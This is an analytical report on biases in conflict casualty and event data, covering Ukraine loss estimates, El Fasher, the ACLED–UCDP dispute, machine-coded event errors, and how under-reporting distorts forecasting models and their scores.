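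When a country opens up to more scrutiny, recorded killings can rise while actual killings fall. Suppose the army kills 100 people one year and 80 the next, while NGOs gain access and the share of killings that the government admits rises from 30 to 60 percent. The government's count then rises from 30 to 48, a 60 percent increase, although actual killings fell by 20 percent.

Keeping NGOs out is not always in a government's interest. Gibilisco and Steinberg find that a government does best when investigations are either very cheap or very expensive, and worse in between. A plausible reason is that the public trusts a government's silence when an NGO could easily have checked it. This is all theory, and nobody can look up K, L or r for a real government. It does predict that official records will improve where independent investigators can work and get worse where they can't.

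### What soldiers log and what reporters hear

Armies have less reason to falsify their internal records, which they don't write for the public, but these records are also selective. Sloboda and colleagues (2013) compared Iraq Body Count, a project that counts violent deaths in Iraq largely from press reports, with sources that did not come from journalists. According to Vesco and colleagues, the press tended to miss incidents with few deaths. It was more likely than the military to report incidents involving civilians, while military sources mostly recorded the deaths of combatants.

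Adding military logs to a news-based dataset for Iraq would therefore fill in many small clashes but improve coverage of civilian victims less. The logs also rely on the army's judgment of who was a combatant, and soldiers have a stake in that judgment.

This affects how reliable the Afghan comparisons are, because they used American military logs as their reference record. The logs are among the best wartime records of insurgent attacks, which Weidmann needed to test the effect of phones, but they are much weaker on the killing of civilians in villages that no patrol visited.

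### Casualty claims in Ukraine

Each side in a war gains from making the enemy's losses look large and its own look small. On 21 September 2022 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine. Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510 in the same week.

UCDP staff usually trust a warring party that admits its own losses and are more doubtful when it claims losses on the other side, according to project leader Therese Pettersson in NPR's *Global violence reaches record levels due to war and attacks on civilians* (2026). Admitted losses are a safe minimum, but the true number can be far higher.

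Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, tried to estimate the actual losses and the bias of each type of source at the same time. They collected 4,609 claims about losses of soldiers, civilians and equipment. Ukrainian sources made 3,858 of the claims, Russian sources 247 and open-source investigators 169. The United Nations, American and British sources made fewer than 100 each. Nearly all the claims were running totals, and the model treats the expected size of such a claim as

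claimed total = actual total × e^β

where β is the bias of that type of source when it reports on that country and that category of loss. If e^β is 1, the source is right on average, and if it is 2, the source doubles the number. The model also assumes that losses change fairly smoothly from day to day and that different kinds of loss tend to move together. A claim about tanks can then help fill a gap in the claims about soldiers.

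The table gives the estimates of e^β for military deaths.

| Who makes the claim | About Russian deaths | About Ukrainian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Russian sources | 0.3 (likely range 0.1 to 0.5) | 4.3 |
| Ukrainian sources | Nearly 2 (1.0 to 3.4) | No systematic bias found |

The model estimates that 76,687 Russian soldiers (95 percent range 38,670 to 139,772) and 17,223 Ukrainian soldiers (6,219 to 39,105) died in the first year of the war. Given the estimated reporting biases, a coder who relied on Russian sources would record about three Ukrainian soldiers killed for every Russian, while one who relied on Ukrainian sources would record almost nine Russians killed for every Ukrainian. The factor of 0.3 for Russian reports of Russian deaths means that Russian sources left out about 70 percent of their own dead, though Vesco and colleagues cite it as under-reporting "by 30%".

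These estimates depend heavily on the assumption Radford and colleagues make, before seeing the data, that each source is as likely to be too high as too low. Some such assumption is needed because two claims about the same number give two equations with three unknowns, the actual total and two biases, so the claims alone cannot show which side is lying. With only the two September claims and equal doubt about both, the assumption would give the geometric mean, about 18,200 deaths. With all the claims, the model gives 31,532 for that date. If every type of source erred in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong in that direction too. The model also gives each source a single bias for the whole year, so it would not detect a ministry that reported truthfully at first and later stopped.

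Leaked intelligence can also be unreliable. American documents that became public in April 2023 contained estimates of Russian and Ukrainian losses, but Radford and colleagues note reports that someone had probably altered the figures to make Russia's losses look smaller.

UCDP's figures for 2025 also show more deaths on the Russian side, with 77,700 against 14,000 on the Ukrainian side, as Bartlett (2026) reported for NPR in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*. That ratio of about 5.6 to one is close to the 5.5 to one that Radford and colleagues estimated for personnel losses in the first year. However, the UCDP figures cover a different year, and they also come from open sources, including social media, because neither side regularly publishes its casualties. They make it hard to believe that Ukraine was losing more soldiers than Russia, but they don't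 show whether the first-year Russian total was nearer to 40,000 or 140,000.

### El Fasher, October 2025

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, has been at war with the Sudanese army since April 2023. In late October 2025 it captured El Fasher, the last major city in the Darfur region outside its control, after an 18-month siege. The RSF cut off internet and phone networks when it took the city, according to International IDEA's *Sudan* (2025), and its fighters then killed civilians on a very large scale.

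ACLED says its figures for Sudan should be read as a minimum because of frequent blackouts, limits on journalists and poor access. A survey by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which ACLED cites, estimated that violence alone killed over 26,000 people in Khartoum state in the first 14 months of the war, more than ACLED had recorded in the whole country. ACLED says other totals are higher mainly because they include indirect deaths, such as deaths from hunger and lack of medical care, but the survey indicates that uncounted violent deaths also explain part of the difference.

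The recorded toll at El Fasher grew over the following months. ACLED published counts as news came in, including one reported in Adnkronos' *Sudan, October sees sad record of civilian casualties, over 1,500 dead* (2025). The UN human rights office interviewed hundreds of victims and witnesses in late 2025 and reported its findings in February (UN News, 2026). UCDP published its totals for the year in June.

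| Published | What it counts | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Attacks on civilians in and around El Fasher, April 2023 to 24 October 2025 | Over 1,400 | ACLED |
| 4 November 2025 | All deaths in and around El Fasher in October | 2,176, including 1,385 civilians | Adnkronos |
| February 2026 | Killings in the first three days of the offensive | Over 6,000 | UN News |
| June 2026 | Civilians killed in massacres after the capture | Tens of thousands | Bartlett |

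The blackout must account for much of the increase, though not all of it, because the rows differ in scope and ACLED and UCDP have different rules. ACLED's *Fighting moves to Kordofan as Sudan’s east–west divide solidifies* (December 2025) reported at least 4,000 civilians killed in RSF attacks across Sudan in the first eleven months of the year. The UN later documented more killings than that in one city in three days. In early November, RSF sources cited by the Jamestown Foundation had already put the dead at around 7,000, with thousands still uncounted. Under UCDP's rule about admissions, that was the early figure to take seriously.

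The higher numbers depended on survivors who had got out of the city and could talk. Meanwhile, physical evidence was disappearing. According to CounterVortex's *Sudan*, 38 percent of the clusters of bodies that Yale researchers had identified in satellite images were no longer visible by late November, which suggests that someone was systematically removing the dead.

El Fasher also complicates the assumption, used in the argument over African phone coverage, that a massacre gets reported with or without phones. ACLED recorded the massacre within days, but not its full death toll. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000 dead, ACLED's first figure for October included about a tenth of them, though some of the others may have died in November.

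Deaths reported late can also be hard to assign to specific events. In September 2024, ACLED (2024) used a Human Rights Watch report on killings in West Darfur to add 2,635 deaths to its data. It could not tie 723 of the reported deaths to a particular event, so it spread them over 34 clashes and attacks it had coded for the period. This makes the regional total more accurate, but the figures for a single cell and month become partly guesses. UCDP has had the same problem in Rwanda, where mass graves show how many people died but not always in which incident or who killed them.

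A forecaster working in the last weeks of 2025 would have seen very little of this. VIEWS, an early-warning system that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run on UCDP data, forecast 4,300 deaths in Sudan for 2026. PRIO compared this with the roughly 7,200 that UCDP had recorded there so far in 2025, and noted that the forecast had more than doubled in a month. So the system did react to the fall of the city. UCDP's final figure for the fighting between the army and the RSF in 2025 was 12,200, which includes the last weeks of the year and any revisions.

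Perfect reporting of the massacre would not have changed that comparison. The VIEWS figures cover state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government, and UCDP counts massacres of civilians separately, as one-sided violence. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that recorded deaths from one-sided violence rose from 14,200 worldwide in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) names El Fasher as the major reason why the 2025 figure was the highest since 1994. The forecast of 4,300 therefore covered only deaths in state-based conflict, not all the Sudanese likely to die violently.

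A different problem for systems that do forecast all deaths is that their scores can change when the death toll is revised. Suppose that in September 2025 a system had predicted 2,000 deaths for El Fasher in October. The forecast would look almost perfect against ACLED's count as of early November, but it would be too low by a factor of ten against a revised toll of 20,000. A rival forecast of 15,000 would look far too high against the first count and far better than the 2,000 forecast against the second. Revisions can also lower a count. Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts by region* (2026) warns that preliminary UCDP counts may be too high, because some events later turn out not to belong to an armed conflict.

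## What comparisons between datasets show

Military logs and surveys of election monitors exist for only a few places, so researchers more often check one conflict dataset against another. Two datasets can disagree because they define violence differently, draw on different sources, or have coders who turn the same report into different records. Only a difference in sources is evidence that reports are missing, but researchers can't tell from event counts alone which of the three caused a disagreement.

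ACLED and UCDP can differ because of their inclusion rules, the reports their teams find, or their rules for vague locations. A modeller would be right to treat only the second kind of difference as missing violence. If gunmen burn a village and nobody dies, ACLED includes the attack and UCDP leaves it out because it requires at least one death. If gunmen kill two people and only a local radio station covers it, the datasets will differ when one team learns of the broadcast and the other doesn't. If both teams read a report that names only the province, their rules for vague locations will put the attack in different places.

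### UCDP and ACLED in Africa

*In Data We Trust?* (Eck, 2012) compared the two main human-coded datasets for Africa between 1997 and 2010. ACLED had about three times as many events as the other.

| Type of violence | ACLED | UCDP GED | UCDP as a share of ACLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict involving a state | 14,710 | 7,332 | 50% |
| Conflict between non-state groups | 3,537 | 1,283 | 36% |
| Violence against civilians | 16,495 | 2,803 | 17% |
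| Total | 34,742 | 11,418 | 33% |

Definitions explain much of the gap between ACLED and UCDP, because ACLED, unlike UCDP, had no minimum number of deaths and accepted unidentified attackers. ACLED had 859 events in South Africa to UCDP's 13, but only 92 remained after Eck removed those with unidentified parties. A coding rule widened the gap further. When a report described three weeks of fighting in a region, ACLED entered 21 events, one for each day, while UCDP entered a single event with a code for its length.

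ACLED's wider definition and the daily rule should both give it the higher count everywhere. But UCDP had 2,371 events in Algeria to ACLED's 798, and 177 in the Republic of Congo to ACLED's 21. Most likely ACLED lacked some of UCDP's sources or overlooked events in the sources it did have. The Algerian gap is therefore better evidence of missing reports than the larger gap in Zimbabwe, where ACLED had 3,399 events to UCDP's 40.

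Eck also checked each project's coding accuracy by rereading the text that coders had attached to the records for one randomly chosen year in Algeria and one in Burundi. In Algeria in 1997, 52 percent of ACLED's 116 events contained at least one error, compared with 5 percent of UCDP's 128. In Burundi in 2000, the shares were 25 percent of ACLED's 496 events and 2 percent of UCDP's 188. One ACLED record described rebels trying to cross into Tanzania through Musumba, in south-eastern Burundi, but the coder had picked a different Musumba, some 150 km away in a northern province that does not border Tanzania.

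The most common error was coding a location as exact when the news report placed the attack only near a town or somewhere in a region. Across Africa, ACLED coded 77 percent of its violent events as exactly located, compared with 29 percent for UCDP. Eck doubted ACLED's figure because much of the fighting takes place in open country, where a precise location is rarely available. Anyone who trusted these codes would place rural attacks in towns and conclude that violence is associated with dense population and good roads. Unreported rural attacks produce the same pattern, but here the coders introduced the error into roughly correct news reports.

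Eck worked at Uppsala University, where UCDP is based, and thanked UCDP staff for their help. The check covered two country-years, which Eck chose because ACLED's notes there were long enough to compare with its codes. The error rates may therefore not hold for the rest of Africa, and they describe ACLED as it was around 2011. Still, an error like the one over Musumba can be confirmed on a map, and Eck gave both datasets the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

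### The dispute between ACLED and UCDP

Clionadh Raleigh, who created ACLED, made the opposite case in 2023 with Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke. They compared ACLED with UCDP GED, ICEWS and GDELT and argued that the other projects' definitions, sources and coding choices hide whole patterns of violence. Their main example was Mexico in 2021. ACLED counted 6,739 civilian deaths, 81 percent of all the deaths it recorded there, and ranked Mexico as the most dangerous place in the world for civilians. They found only 28 civilian deaths in UCDP's data. They attributed the difference to UCDP's rules about who counts as an attacker, since Mexican cartels often kill through anonymous gangs that journalists are afraid to name.

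UCDP's director, Öberg, responded in *Measurement Sophistry* (2025), pointing out that the 28 deaths come from only one of UCDP's categories, one-sided violence. UCDP also counts civilians who die in battles and in fights between gangs, but under other categories. In total it recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and listed the rest as unknown. From the 81 percent, Öberg worked out that ACLED's total was about 8,320, less than half of UCDP's.

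The comparison of 28 with 6,739 is therefore misleading about which dataset records more of the killing. The two projects differ in how they classify a death when the report doesn't say whether the person belonged to a gang. UCDP's figures allow for anywhere from 110 to roughly 18,700 civilian deaths, a range that includes ACLED's 6,739. Öberg doubts that anyone can confidently separate civilians from gang members using the reports. That is a fair reason to write "unknown", but it leaves a user who needs a count of civilian deaths with almost nothing. A model that uses UCDP's one-sided deaths as its label for danger to civilians will also wrongly learn that Mexico is nearly safe.

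Öberg does not explain why UCDP's total was more than twice ACLED's. As in Algeria, the gap is the opposite of what the two projects' definitions would predict, so it may reflect differences in which reports each project finds or accepts.

| Case | The charge against UCDP | Öberg's reply | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokot militias in Kenya, 1997–2020 | UCDP has no record of them, while ACLED has about 600 deaths | UCDP has nine conflicts involving the Pokot and over twice as many deaths | Misread UCDP data |
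| "Drug war" in the Philippines | UCDP misses most of the killings | The killings are outside UCDP's categories, and the comparison mixed fatal with non-fatal events | Definition |
| Attacks on officials and poll workers in Madagascar | UCDP has none of them | They are outside UCDP's scope | Definition |
| Syria, 2017 | Projects that rely on traditional media miss what local groups report | UCDP used all but one of the local sources in question | No UCDP data in the comparison |

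UCDP's public website lists the conflicts in the Pokot case, which settles it. Öberg accepts that the Madagascar events are missing from GED but denies that this is a flaw, since UCDP never set out to record them. None of the cases, Mexico included, shows that UCDP missed violence because it read fewer sources. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke have a good general argument for local sources, but ACLED's revision for Togo supports it better than the cases they chose.

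Öberg mainly objects to the design of the comparison. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke used ACLED as the yardstick, so events that only ACLED had recorded counted against UCDP, but violence that only UCDP had recorded did not count against ACLED. As an example of what this misses, Öberg cites the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. UCDP recorded more than 162,000 deaths there in 2022, the most of any conflict that year, yet ACLED's review of 2022 did not mention the war among the deadliest. This omission does not prove that the events were missing from ACLED's data, but it undermines the idea that a broader definition guarantees more complete coverage.

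#### How much local reporting each project needs

Öberg says that UCDP finds events in more than a thousand outlets and organisations a year. Its most-used sources since 2018 include the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, the Myanmar outlet The Irrawaddy and a local newspaper in Tijuana. This answers the criticism that UCDP relies on a fixed list of international media. Öberg's figure does not show how many events came from each source, so most could still come from a few wire services.

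Öberg also argues that UCDP depends less on local sources than ACLED does. News of a deadly attack in a major war tends to spread from the local press to national and international outlets, but a small protest about a local issue interests few people outside the town. ACLED aims to record both. It also records some troop movements, which are even harder to learn about. When Croicu and Eck compared ACLED's troop movements in Darfur with those logged by United Nations peacekeepers, no event appeared on both lists. So a dataset with a broad definition can contain more events than a narrower one and still miss a larger share of the events that fit its definition.

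That argument is strongest for wars that already have international attention. It is weaker for a killing in a remote district with no known war, which may be reported only on local radio. UCDP's narrower scope doesn't help there, and people who use its data for forecasting care about exactly those places because a new conflict would begin there.

The two sides also disagree about whether definitions should change over time. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke think that a fixed definition misses violence as armed groups take new forms. Öberg replies that nobody can measure a trend if the definition keeps changing. For training a model on decades of data, Öberg has the better argument, because a label should mean the same thing in 1995 and 2025. But a constant definition does not keep the detection probability constant, because fewer events are recorded under any definition when local newspapers close.

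#### How far to trust either side

Neither side of this dispute is independent. ACLED's *Comparing Conflict Data* (2019) had already contrasted its rivals' data with ACLED's "relative advantages". Öberg's reply appeared in UCDP's own paper series after the journal that had printed the original article rejected it. According to Öberg, both reviewers recommended publication, but the editor decided that the reply did not challenge the article's core premises. Öberg refused to sign ACLED's user agreement, which until October 2023 barred uses of the data that might harm ACLED, and so had to work from published figures rather than reanalyse ACLED's records.

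In *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, a later journal article, Öberg and Yilmaz (2025) attribute the differences mostly to auxiliary coding rules (secondary rules that coders apply alongside the main definitions), to how each project evaluates its sources, and to misrepresentation of UCDP's data. This explanation fits Mexico, where the 28 deaths came from a misreading and the remaining gap on civilians depends largely on how coders treat victims of unknown status. It fits the Philippines and Madagascar less well, because a difference in definitions is enough to explain those cases. Öberg is right where outsiders can check the facts, as with the Pokot and the 28 deaths. The exchange does not establish how much violence both datasets miss.

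### Duplicates, false events and misplaced events

Comparisons of machine-coded with human-coded data have shown larger errors. Hammond and Weidmann (2014), in *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence*, compared GDELT with two human-coded datasets. They called the overall correlation "mediocre" and found major geographic bias at the local level. They suggested that researchers studying local conflict might want to wait for a more reliable way to locate events.

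Part of the problem was how software chose a location. According to *Measurement of event data from text* (2025), older systems often used the byline, the place where a reporter filed the story. If a reporter in the capital wrote about a raid 600 km away, the software could put the raid in the capital, or even in the city where the news organisation has its headquarters. When GDELT had only the name of a country, or a village that it could not find, it used the country's midpoint. Some remote attacks therefore appeared in an empty part of the map or in the capital, adding to the extra coverage that capitals already get.

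In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to analyse kidnappings in Nigeria after the mass abduction of schoolgirls from Chibok, and concluded that the federal capital's territory had an unusually high rate. That territory lies near the centre of Nigeria, and GDELT had placed kidnappings there when it had no exact location for them. The site also reported a steep rise in kidnappings, much of which came from repeated records of the Chibok abduction. It later apologised for the analysis.

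Duplicates like these arise because software has trouble telling that two stories describe the same event. GDELT linked repeated reports only within the 15-minute window in which an event first appeared. ICEWS removed a repeated story from the same publisher, but kept copies of one agency story that several newspapers had printed. The expected number of records is

records = attacks × detection probability × records per detected attack

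and the last two factors tend to rise together. Suppose armed men raid ten villages, the press covers each raid with probability 0.3, and each covered raid produces one record. The dataset will have about three records. If a single bombing in the capital is certain to make the news and produces 20 records, the capital will look almost seven times as violent as the ten villages combined. Duplicates therefore amplify the bias that was already in the reporting.

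False events are records of attacks that never happened. ICEWS recorded abductions in 2018 in Chikore, Zimbabwe, a place that does not exist. The stories were about Simba Chikore, a former airline executive and son-in-law of the former president, Robert Mugabe. In June 2019 it recorded 25 fights with artillery and tanks between the United States and Iran in Washington, although the two governments were only exchanging hostile statements.

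Even a low error rate can produce many false events, because most news stories do not describe an attack. Dai and colleagues tested a newer event coder in 2022, mostly on artificial news sentences. *Measurement of event data from text* reports that the coder missed only 15 events but recorded events in 53 sentences that contained none. If about 1,000 of the 40,000 test sentences contained no event, as the stated mix implies, the false alarm rate was about 5 percent. If a system with the same error rates read 100,000 stories, of which 5,000 described an attack, it would find nearly all of the real attacks and add about 5,000 that never happened, so about half of its records would be false.

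### What newer machine-coded data can do

POLECAT avoids some of these errors. It takes the location from the body of the story rather than the byline, and it keeps an event even when it finds no location. It also looks for the event's date in the text, whereas older systems usually used the date of publication. In tests of extracting each detail, its software did better than a simpler system built on BERT, an earlier language model.

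| Detail | POLECAT's software | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Who was on the receiving end | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Date | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Location | 69.5% | 69.2% |

The improvement is clear for actors but negligible for locations, the detail that mattered most in Hammond and Weidmann's test. If errors in the four details were independent, the software would get all four right for only about 30 percent of events. Errors probably cluster in confusing stories, which would raise that share, but the share cannot exceed 69 percent, the software's accuracy on the weakest detail.

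Leaving unknown locations blank is better than assigning them to the capital, but an event without a location cannot go into a forecaster's grid, so the cell where it happened gets a zero. POLECAT also translates news from six other languages into English before coding it. Machine translation loses more information from languages with little digital text, and people speak such languages in some war zones.

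The newest systems make human and machine coding harder to distinguish. GDELT Cloud's *Conflict Data* generates records from clusters of news stories using ACLED's categories, though ACLED does not produce the records. Shared categories make the two sets of records easier to compare, but the software may still classify a report differently from ACLED's researchers. ACLED has also begun to use automated tagging and some AI, according to Hart. As producers adopt similar software, agreement between their datasets will become weaker evidence that either has coded a story correctly, because the software may make the same mistakes in both.

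### Why agreement is not enough

POLECAT's scores measure whether the software correctly extracted the information in the text. *Human Rights Violations in Space* (Stundal, Bagozzi and colleagues, 2021) calls this internal validity. External validity is whether the records match what happened. Better software improves internal validity, but news coverage limits how much it can improve external validity.

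Two datasets that use the same newspapers can agree closely and both be badly wrong. Suppose a country has 1,000 attacks, 400 in towns and 600 in villages. The press reports three quarters of the town attacks and one sixth of the village attacks. Two teams read that press, and each independently finds 90 percent of the reported attacks.

| | Attacks | Reported in the press | In dataset A | In dataset B | In both |
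|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 400 | 300 | 270 | 270 | 243 |
| Villages | 600 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 360 | 360 | 324 |

Two datasets can overlap heavily and still share the same bias. Each dataset here contains 90 percent of the other's events, but each misses 640 attacks. Villages account for a quarter of the violence recorded in both datasets, although 60 percent of the actual violence took place there.

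An independent reference record can reveal this bias even if it is far from complete. Suppose a group with its own observers logs half of all attacks, in towns and villages alike. Its list has 200 attacks in towns and 300 in villages, of which dataset A contains about 135 and 45. This gives detection probabilities of 67.5 and 15 percent, which are the true values even though the group missed 500 attacks. The method works because the group's chance of logging an attack does not depend on whether the press reported it. If the group had compiled its list from the same newspapers, dataset A would contain 90 percent of the list, and the comparison would again look reassuring.

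#### A test in Colombia

Stundal and colleagues compared datasets with a reference record of violence against civilians by the FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group, between 2002 and 2009. The record came from CINEP, a Colombian research centre that has documented the conflict for more than 40 years. It uses national and regional newspapers, testimony from victims, and reports by NGOs and the government. For each of 1,116 municipalities, they noted whether each dataset had at least one such act of violence.

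ICEWS, the machine-coded dataset, matched CINEP in 73.4 percent of municipalities, and UCDP GED, the human-coded one, matched it in 78.5 percent. These figures sound better than they are, since many matches are municipalities where neither list has any violence. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For both datasets, agreement was between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, GED would have matched CINEP in at least 64 percent of municipalities by chance.

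ICEWS and GED both under-reported the violence, especially in the west and south. In both, under-reporting was related to a municipality's population and how rugged its terrain was, but not to its distance from Bogotá. A separate check of five municipalities near the capital and five far from it also found no clear difference, though ten places are too few to settle the matter. Comparing only these two datasets would have wrongly suggested peace in the places in the south where both recorded no events.

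The two datasets also had different errors when compared with the reference record. GED appeared to miss more violence, because ICEWS draws on more news sources, but GED's locations were more accurate for the events it did have. ICEWS agreed with CINEP in about 57 fewer municipalities than GED did, so if it also missed fewer violent ones, it must have recorded violence in more municipalities where CINEP had none. Some of those records were probably false or misplaced, and others may have been real attacks that CINEP lacked. Statistical models built on the two datasets predicted where CINEP recorded violence about equally well.

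On this evidence, the choice between human and machine coding mattered less in Colombia than the news that both relied on. Colombia is one country and had an active press, so this may not hold elsewhere. GED only includes events with a death, so some of the events it seems to miss may fall outside its definition, which would make it look less complete than it was. CINEP also draws on newspapers, so it was less likely to list attacks that never reached the press. This would make both the human-coded and machine-coded datasets look more complete than they were.

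## How missing events change what a model learns

Conflict event data leaves out attacks that the news didn't report, so a forecasting model trained on it has no record of them. How much this distorts its forecasts depends on which attacks are missing, and simple probability is enough to work out most of the consequences.

### Two districts with the same violence

Suppose attacks in a district happen at random times, at an average rate of L a month, and a dataset records each one with probability p, independently of the others. The number of attacks in a month then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. Removing some attacks at random leaves another Poisson distribution with the lower average Lp, so

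P(the dataset shows violence in a given month) = 1 − exp(−Lp)

Take two districts with equally many attacks. One has phone coverage and the other is remote and has none.

| | Connected district | Remote district |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attacks a month (L) | 2 | 2 |
| Detection probability (p) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Recorded attacks a month (Lp) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one attack in a month | 0.865 | 0.865 |
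| Chance that the dataset shows at least one | 0.835 | 0.451 |

A model trained on many such districts, with phone coverage among its features, will estimate that coverage triples the number of attacks. A logistic regression that predicts only whether a month is violent will estimate that coverage multiplies the odds of violence by about six. The true effect is zero in both cases. More years of data would narrow the uncertainty around these estimates without moving them toward zero.

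The records from the remote district are also misleading in months with no recorded violence. Missed attacks still occur at a rate of L(1 − p), so the chance that such a month had at least one attack is 1 − exp(−L(1 − p)), which is 18 percent in the connected district and 75 percent in the remote one.

Missing events can also reverse the ranking of two districts. A district with three attacks a month and a detection probability p of 0.3 averages 0.9 recorded attacks a month, while one with 1.5 attacks and a p of 0.9 averages 1.35. The first district has twice as many attacks, but a model trained on the recorded events will rank it as safer. This happens whenever the ratio between the detection probabilities (here 3) is larger than the ratio between the attack rates (here 2).

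The formula assumes that the dataset misses attacks independently of each other. If an army closes a district for whole months, the missed attacks are concentrated in those months, and the yes-or-no label misses more of the months with violence. Suppose the remote district has full coverage in 30 percent of months and none in the rest. It still averages 0.6 recorded attacks a month, but the share of months with recorded violence falls from 45 to 26 percent.

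#### Why the records cannot reveal the problem

A recorded rate of 0.6 attacks a month is equally consistent with two attacks a month and a 30 percent chance of detection, six attacks and a 10 percent chance, or 0.6 attacks and perfect coverage. Recorded counts depend only on the product of the true rate and the detection probability, a result that *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) credits to Moreno and Giron (1998). Models that estimate the detection probability therefore need outside information. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) shows that the two cannot be told apart if no observation is known to be complete. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points to variables related to reporting and others related to the events themselves as sources of this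 information.

The same ambiguity appears in real conflict data. In *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026), the number of ACLED events in African countries has a correlation of 0.59 with population. The paper acknowledges that more populous countries could have more violence or a greater capacity to report it. It takes the regional patterns in the data as grounds for using ACLED as a consistent record of reported violence, but a consistent record can still be biased.

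### Labels and features from the same records

Incomplete labels are enough to produce the false effect of phone coverage. If a modeller left phone coverage out, other features would take its place. Population, roads and distance to the capital all vary with how easily news gets out. The most effective substitute is past recorded violence, which nearly every conflict forecasting model uses.

Recorded violence is a good stand-in because it contains the same errors as the label. Over a year, the connected district has about 22 recorded attacks and the remote one about 7. A model with this count as a feature can nearly always tell the two apart, and will forecast a probability of about 0.835 for the connected district and 0.451 for the remote one. A cruder forecaster might give both the average, 0.643.

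Forecasters often use the *Brier score* to compare probability forecasts of violence. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a violent month and 0 for a peaceful one, so lower scores are better.

| | Score against recorded violence | Score against actual violence |
|---|---|---|
| Model with past recorded violence | 0.193 | 0.203 |
| Same forecast for both districts | 0.230 | 0.166 |

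The model looks 16 percent better than the crude forecast when scored against the records, but it is 22 percent worse against what actually happened, because it has learned only which district has better reporting. Testing on months the model has not seen will not expose this, because those months come from the same dataset.

Features can also mislead a model when the labels are right. Suppose a modeller trains only on well-covered countries, to get reliable labels, and then applies the model elsewhere. In the training data, a place with 0.6 recorded attacks a month really was fairly quiet. The model will treat a remote district with the same recorded rate as equally quiet, even if it actually has two attacks a month.

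Some records of killings in Syria left out the warning signs of an alleged massacre. Price and Ball (2014), in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, compared four lists of people killed in the province of Tartus. All four show a large peak in May 2013, when the massacre was alleged to have taken place in Banias. Three of them show little violence before or after it, but the list of the Violations Documentation Centre, a Syrian monitoring group, shows killings rising month by month for a year. A model trained on any of the other three would have had little basis for learning that a slow rise in killings can be a warning. Price and Ball caution that the Centre's list may have gaps too.

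#### Many small killings or a few large ones

Models that forecast death counts have a further problem, because large attacks are easier to detect than small ones. Price and Ball cite Carpenter and colleagues, who compared Iraq Body Count with the American military logs. About 94 percent of events with at least 20 deaths had a likely match in both sources, compared with 17 percent of single killings. Price and Ball also found that larger events in Iraq Body Count tended to have more sources. Nearly a third of the single killings it recorded had only one source, so many others probably had none.

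Suppose a district has 100 single killings in a year and five attacks that kill 20 people each. Half of the 200 victims die in large attacks. If a dataset records a fifth of the single killings and 95 percent of the large attacks, it will contain on average 20 deaths from single killings and 95 from large attacks. A model trained on it will learn that more than 80 percent of victims die in large attacks. If one armed group mostly uses car bombs and its enemy mostly shoots people one at a time, the model will also overestimate the bombers' share of the killing.

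### Thresholds

Many forecasts predict a category, such as whether a country is in conflict, and that category can depend on UCDP's threshold of 25 recorded deaths a year. If a conflict kills 40 people in a year but the dataset records only 20 of the deaths, it is not counted as a conflict.

If each event is recorded with probability p, a threshold of 25 recorded deaths corresponds on average to 25/p actual deaths, which is about 28 where p is 0.9, 50 where it is 0.5 and 100 where it is 0.25. The cut-off is quite sharp. If p is 0.5 and each death is a separate event, a conflict with 40 deaths has an 8 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and one with 60 deaths has a 92 percent chance.

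These are plausible numbers for small wars. Vesco and colleagues asked UCDP's own coders how many people they thought had died in events with a given recorded toll. For events with one recorded death, the answers imply an actual average of about two, and for events with 100, about 130. By these estimates, a dyad with 20 recorded events of one death each would have caused around 40 deaths, but its recorded toll of 20 would still fall short of the 25-death threshold. The estimates also leave out events that nobody reported.

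Thresholds also delay the recorded start of a war. Suppose the threshold is 25 deaths a year and deaths double every year, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. With complete records, the war starts in the third year. If only half the deaths are recorded, the counts are 5, 10, 20 and 40, and the recorded start moves to the fourth year. A model trained on the year before each recorded start would then learn from a year in which the war had already begun. While deaths keep doubling at this rate, each further halving of the share recorded delays the recorded start by another year.

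The threshold also strengthens the link between past and present violence in the data, because once a dyad has passed it in one year, GED includes the dyad's quieter years too. If two armed groups each kill 15 people in a typical year, GED will include only a group that has passed 25 in at least one year. Places with a recorded conflict in the past will therefore appear to have more low-level violence today, partly because GED records more of it there.

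### Scoring against incomplete records

Incomplete records can make a modeller choose a worse model over a better one. If the dataset shows violence in a share r of months and a forecaster always gives the probability f, the expected Brier score is

r(1 − r) + (f − r)²

The forecaster's expected loss is lowest when the forecast f equals r, the probability that the dataset records violence in a given month. In the remote district, r is 0.451, although violence occurs in 86.5 percent of months.

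| Forecast for the remote district | Score against recorded violence | Score against actual violence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.865, the true probability | 0.419 | 0.117 |
| 0.451, learned from the records | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| 0.5, a coin toss | 0.250 | 0.250 |

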